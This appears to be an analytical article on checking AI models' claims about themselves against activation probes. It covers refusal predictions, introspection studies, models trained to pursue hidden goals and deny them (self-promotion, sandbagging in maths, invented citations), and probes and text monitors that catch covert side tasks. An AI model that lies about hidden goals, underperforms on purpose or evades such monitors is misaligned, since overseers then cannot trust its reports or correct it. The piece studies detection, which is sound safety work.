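The models' confidence did not always indicate whether their predictions were right. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence rating to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were right. Only 76.3% of Llama's highest-confidence predictions were right, which is below its overall accuracy, and 80% of GPT-5.2's errors had the highest confidence rating.

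The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. The Claude models and GPT-5.2 often decline part of a request and help with the rest. When Gondil counted only full refusals, their accuracy changed by 15 to 32 percentage points, and GPT-5.2's fell to 56.8%.

Gondil used no probe, so the study can't show whether a probe would have detected the wrong predictions. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which may predict their refusals better or worse.

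### Updating on the probe's score

When a model says "I would refuse", an auditor needs to know how often that prediction comes true, which can differ from the model's overall accuracy. Sonnet 4 predicted 60 refusals that did not happen and missed 3 that did. Combined with the refusal rates that Gondil reports, these counts imply that it predicted about 294 refusals, of which about 234 (80%) happened. When it predicted that it would answer, it was right more than 99% of the time.

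Suppose, then, that 80% of "I would refuse" claims are true, and that a probe reads the activations when the request itself arrives. The probe's sensitivity is its recall, and its specificity is one minus its false positive rate. If both are 90% and the probe predicts a refusal, the probability that the claim is true is

0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.97.

If the probe predicts an answer, the probability is 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31. A probe with 60% sensitivity and specificity changes much less:

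| Sensitivity and specificity | Claim true if the probe predicts refusal | Claim true if the probe predicts an answer | Disagreements per 100 claims | False claims among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 31% | 26 | 18 |
| 60% | 86% | 73% | 44 | 12 |

When the weaker probe disagrees with a claim, the claim is still probably true, because the probe is wrong in 32 of the 44 disagreements.

A good probe can also add little when the model's claims are already very reliable. For Sonnet 4, 99.5% of "I would answer" claims are true. If the 90% probe predicts a refusal, such a claim still has a 96% chance of being true.

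### When the claim and the probe respond to the same thing

These calculations assume that the probe's errors are independent of the model's. Specifically, among requests that the model answers, the probe must be no more likely to predict a refusal when the model wrongly predicted one than when the model correctly predicted that it would answer. This assumption is doubtful if the probe and the model's prediction both respond to how harmful a request sounds, and some refusal probes do detect harmfulness instead of refusal.

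Gondil's results suggest that the models' predictions may also depend largely on how harmful a request is. Sonnet 4 was wrong about 20.7% of the "likely harmful" requests at level 4 and 9.0% of the "borderline" ones at level 3, and in nearly all of its errors it predicted a refusal that didn't happen. The model's own harm rating was the best predictor of its errors, although the correlation was only 0.27. Asking for that rating in the same prompt as the prediction may have strengthened the correlation.

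A simple rule would have predicted refusals about as well as Sonnet 4 did. The model seems to have refused 0.3% of the requests at level 3, 57% at level 4 and all of those at level 5. Predicting refusal only for requests at levels 4 and 5 would therefore have been about 93% accurate. The rule's cutoff was chosen with knowledge of the results, but the rule uses no information about the model's internal states.

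A probe can be accurate and still add nothing to the model's own prediction if both depend on the same cue. As an extreme example, suppose that 300 out of 1,000 requests sound harmful, and the model says that it would refuse exactly those. It actually refuses 240 of them, plus 10 that sound harmless. A probe that detects only how harmful a request sounds predicts a refusal for the same 300. Its sensitivity is 240/250 = 96% and its specificity is 690/750 = 92%, so it looks better than the 90% probe above. But it predicts a refusal whenever the model does, whether or not the model is right, so the probability that an "I would refuse" claim is true is 80% both before and after the auditor sees the probe's score.

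Real probes probably fall between independence and this extreme. In the next table, the probe predicts a refusal for 90% of the true claims throughout, and for a varying share of the false claims.

| False claims for which the probe predicts refusal | Claim true if the probe predicts refusal | Claim true if the probe predicts an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 31% |
| 50% | 88% | 44% |
| 80% | 82% | 67% |
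| 90% | 80% | 80% |

Researchers therefore need to measure a probe's sensitivity and specificity separately for cases where the model says it would refuse and cases where it says it would answer. The informative cases are those in which the model's prediction is wrong, but an ordinary test set contains few of them. Of Sonnet 4's 900 responses, 60 followed a false "I would refuse" and 3 followed a false "I would answer". If a probe detected half of the 60, the margin of error on that rate would be about 13 percentage points. Three cases are too few to give a useful estimate.

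Experiments on introspection have had the same problem. In one, researchers trained a probe on a model's activations for sentences about ethical and unethical actions, then split the sentences into two groups by probe score. After seeing some labelled examples, the model could predict a new sentence's group well above chance, as if it could observe its own activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) repeated the experiment with a probe trained on shuffled labels, so that the probe's direction was unrelated to ethics. The model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the larger group.

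In another version of the experiment, where the groups came from the direction along which the activations varied most, Singh and colleagues found that a classifier could match or exceed the model's accuracy using only the input vectors for the words, before any layer had processed them. So a model's report can match a probe on its own activations only because both follow the meaning of the sentence. The experiments don't rule out that models have access to their internal states, because an arbitrary direction may just be hard to learn from a few examples.

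Other researchers have reported evidence of such access. *Looking Inward* (2024) defines introspection as access to facts about oneself that can't be derived from the training data alone. It reports that models could use introspection to predict some of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, but struggled when the behaviour involved long outputs, such as a story. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning that they have information about how they will behave that an outside observer could not infer, but the models' performance did not transfer easily between tasks.

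If a model's claims draw on privileged access, they may be wrong about different requests than a probe that detects harm, and combining the two would be more useful than in the extreme example. Gondil's study can't settle this for refusals because no outside predictor was tested on the same requests. One could test whether the probe helps by predicting refusals from the model's claim, confidence and harm rating, then adding the probe's score and checking whether predictions on new requests improve.

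### Reports about the effects of fine-tuning

Some studies have compared probes with self-reports directly. For *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) downloaded 213 versions of Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B that other people had fine-tuned for many different purposes. They measured how readily each model complied with 1,523 harmful prompts in 13 categories, then asked it whether it was safer than the original model in a given category, riskier, or about the same.

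Yoshida and colleagues trained the probe on other models or categories whose changes were known, so that it could predict the answer from the activations at the end of this question. They also trained an introspection adapter, a small added module that makes a fine-tuned model report its changes more accurately. The table gives accuracy in percent, first for Qwen and then for Gemma.

| Test cases | Most common training label | Model's own answer | Probe | Answer with adapter |
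|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 64.6 / 53.7 | 12.9 / 29.4 | 66.4 / 50.9 | 72.6 / 60.6 |
| Familiar models, new categories | 43.7 / 45.0 | 26.7 / 23.2 | 64.8 / 64.7 | 66.9 / 61.2 |
| New models, new categories | 48.4 / 51.0 | 22.3 / 31.8 | 45.0 / 47.1 | 56.3 / 51.9 |

The models' own answers were less accurate than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The question was hard because a fine-tuned model has no record of how the original behaved. The probe did much better, but on new models it was about as accurate as always giving the most common label, or less accurate. It did better on a score that weights each label equally, though even by that score it was only slightly better than random guessing on new Gemma models and new categories.

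The comparison also favours the probe, because Yoshida and colleagues trained it on examples and gave the unaided models no training. With an adapter, the models' answers were at least about as accurate as the probe's in most of these tests. Much of the gap between probe and self-report therefore seems to come from the training rather than from an advantage of activations over words. The test set contained only about 20 new models, so small differences mean little.

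### Denials of a hidden goal

*Telling FIBS* compares probes with self-reports on eight versions of Qwen3.6 27B that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny it. For each version, the task was to distinguish false denials of its own goal from true denials of goals it didn't have. After each denial, the researchers added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" The probe read activations with an answer already filled in. The self-report score measured how much more probability the model gave to admitting a lie than to denying it. This score can reveal a lie even when the answer a user would see is another denial.

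The last two columns give the share of lies caught when at most 2% of honest denials raise a false alarm.

| Hidden behaviour | AUC, probe | AUC, self-report | Lies caught, probe | Lies caught, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids helping with harm to animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Praises the work of Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
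| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Underperforms in maths | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Promotes a cloud provider | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |

The probe and the self-report score both had a median AUC of 0.91, and the median share of lies caught was 40% for the probe and 39% for the score. (The median of 0.94 mentioned earlier comes from seven of these models and a probe applied to the denials without a follow-up question.) On average, the probe was no better than the self-report score, which is computed from the model's own output probabilities, although each method was clearly better for some models.

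How much the probe adds depends on how many lies it catches that the self-report score misses. For the model that assumes the user is male, the probe caught 115 of 456 lies and the self-report score caught 276, but these totals don't show how many lies both caught. If the self-report score also caught all 115, using both methods catches 61% of the lies, the same as the score alone. If there is no overlap, the two methods together catch 86%, with false alarms on up to 4% of honest denials.

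The model that promotes a cloud provider offers a cleaner test than the others because it has its hidden goal only when the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer. The same denial is therefore a lie to an enterprise customer but true for a user on the free tier. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free users. A monitor that sees only the denial cannot distinguish these cases. But on the free tier, the probe still tended to score denials of this goal higher than denials of other goals, with an AUC of 0.75, although all of them were true. Some of the score therefore seems to depend on the topic of the question rather than on whether the model is lying.

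The probe had a larger advantage on politically sensitive questions, which models developed in China often answer falsely. On models with at least 9 billion parameters, the probes had AUCs of 0.98 or more. The self-report score ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 across the Qwen3.5 models, including one below that size, but was 1.00 on Kimi K3.

### Probes and text monitors

*Telling FIBS* also compares probes with text monitors, which are language models that read an AI agent's actions and look for a hidden side task. In two collections of tests, the best probes had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors. The gap was wider at a false positive rate of 1%. On the largest Qwen3.5 model, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a monitor based on Kimi K3.

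The comparison is not quite even, because the text monitors never saw the system prompts that told the agents to pursue the side task, whereas the probes read activations, which those prompts can influence. But detecting the instruction alone would not have been enough, because the researchers counted steps before the side task began as negative cases.

The text monitors also did not see the agents' written reasoning, which can make a large difference. In *Did you lie?*, a language model that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82 on lies that models had learned through fine-tuning, compared with 0.65 for the best probe. But the researchers had kept only training examples whose reasoning showed the hidden belief, which helped the language model that read it.

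### What a disagreement can mean

If the model predicts that it would refuse to explain the lock but the probe's score is low, the prediction may be wrong, or the probe may have failed, for example because the model has been updated since the probe was trained. The model may also refuse in some conversations and answer in others. The disagreement alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

If a model says it would refuse a request and a probe predicts it would answer, the auditor can check by making the request in, say, 30 new conversations. If the model refuses every time, the probe was wrong, and the auditor can be 95% confident that the model answers less than about 10% of the time. If it answers every time, its claim was false. If it refuses 12 times, neither a yes-or-no claim nor a yes-or-no prediction from the probe describes its behaviour well. GPT-5.2 gave mixed results like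 this on 75 of Gondil's 300 requests.

The auditor should repeat one wording several times and also try others, to separate the randomness of the model's responses from the effect of the wording. Gondil's figures combine the two. The auditor should also keep the original conversation's system prompt, since a claim can be true under one system prompt and false under another, as the cloud-provider model shows. A false prediction is not necessarily a lie, because the model may have been mistaken about itself.

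Lies are harder to check, because more samples of a denial don't show whether the model believes it. The probe in *Telling FIBS* did badly on the model trained to underperform in maths. The researchers suggest that in an ordinary conversation this model may not believe it has the hidden goal. When they put an example of its deliberate underperformance earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This supports their explanation, but the probe probably missed something as well, because even without the example the self-report score had an AUC of 0.72, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations had 0.80.

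*Did you lie?* raises the same doubt about many earlier tests. Its survey of seven families of models trained to hide something found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to conceal. One model, trained to treat the user as female, assumed the user was male in 23% of new situations. If such a model says it doesn't know the user's gender and the probe's score is low, the probe may have missed a lie, or the model may not have been lying.

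An auditor who investigates only disagreements will miss the errors that the model and the probe share. In the example with 300 "I would refuse" claims, the auditor would miss all 60 false ones. The auditor should therefore also test some of the claims that the probe supports.
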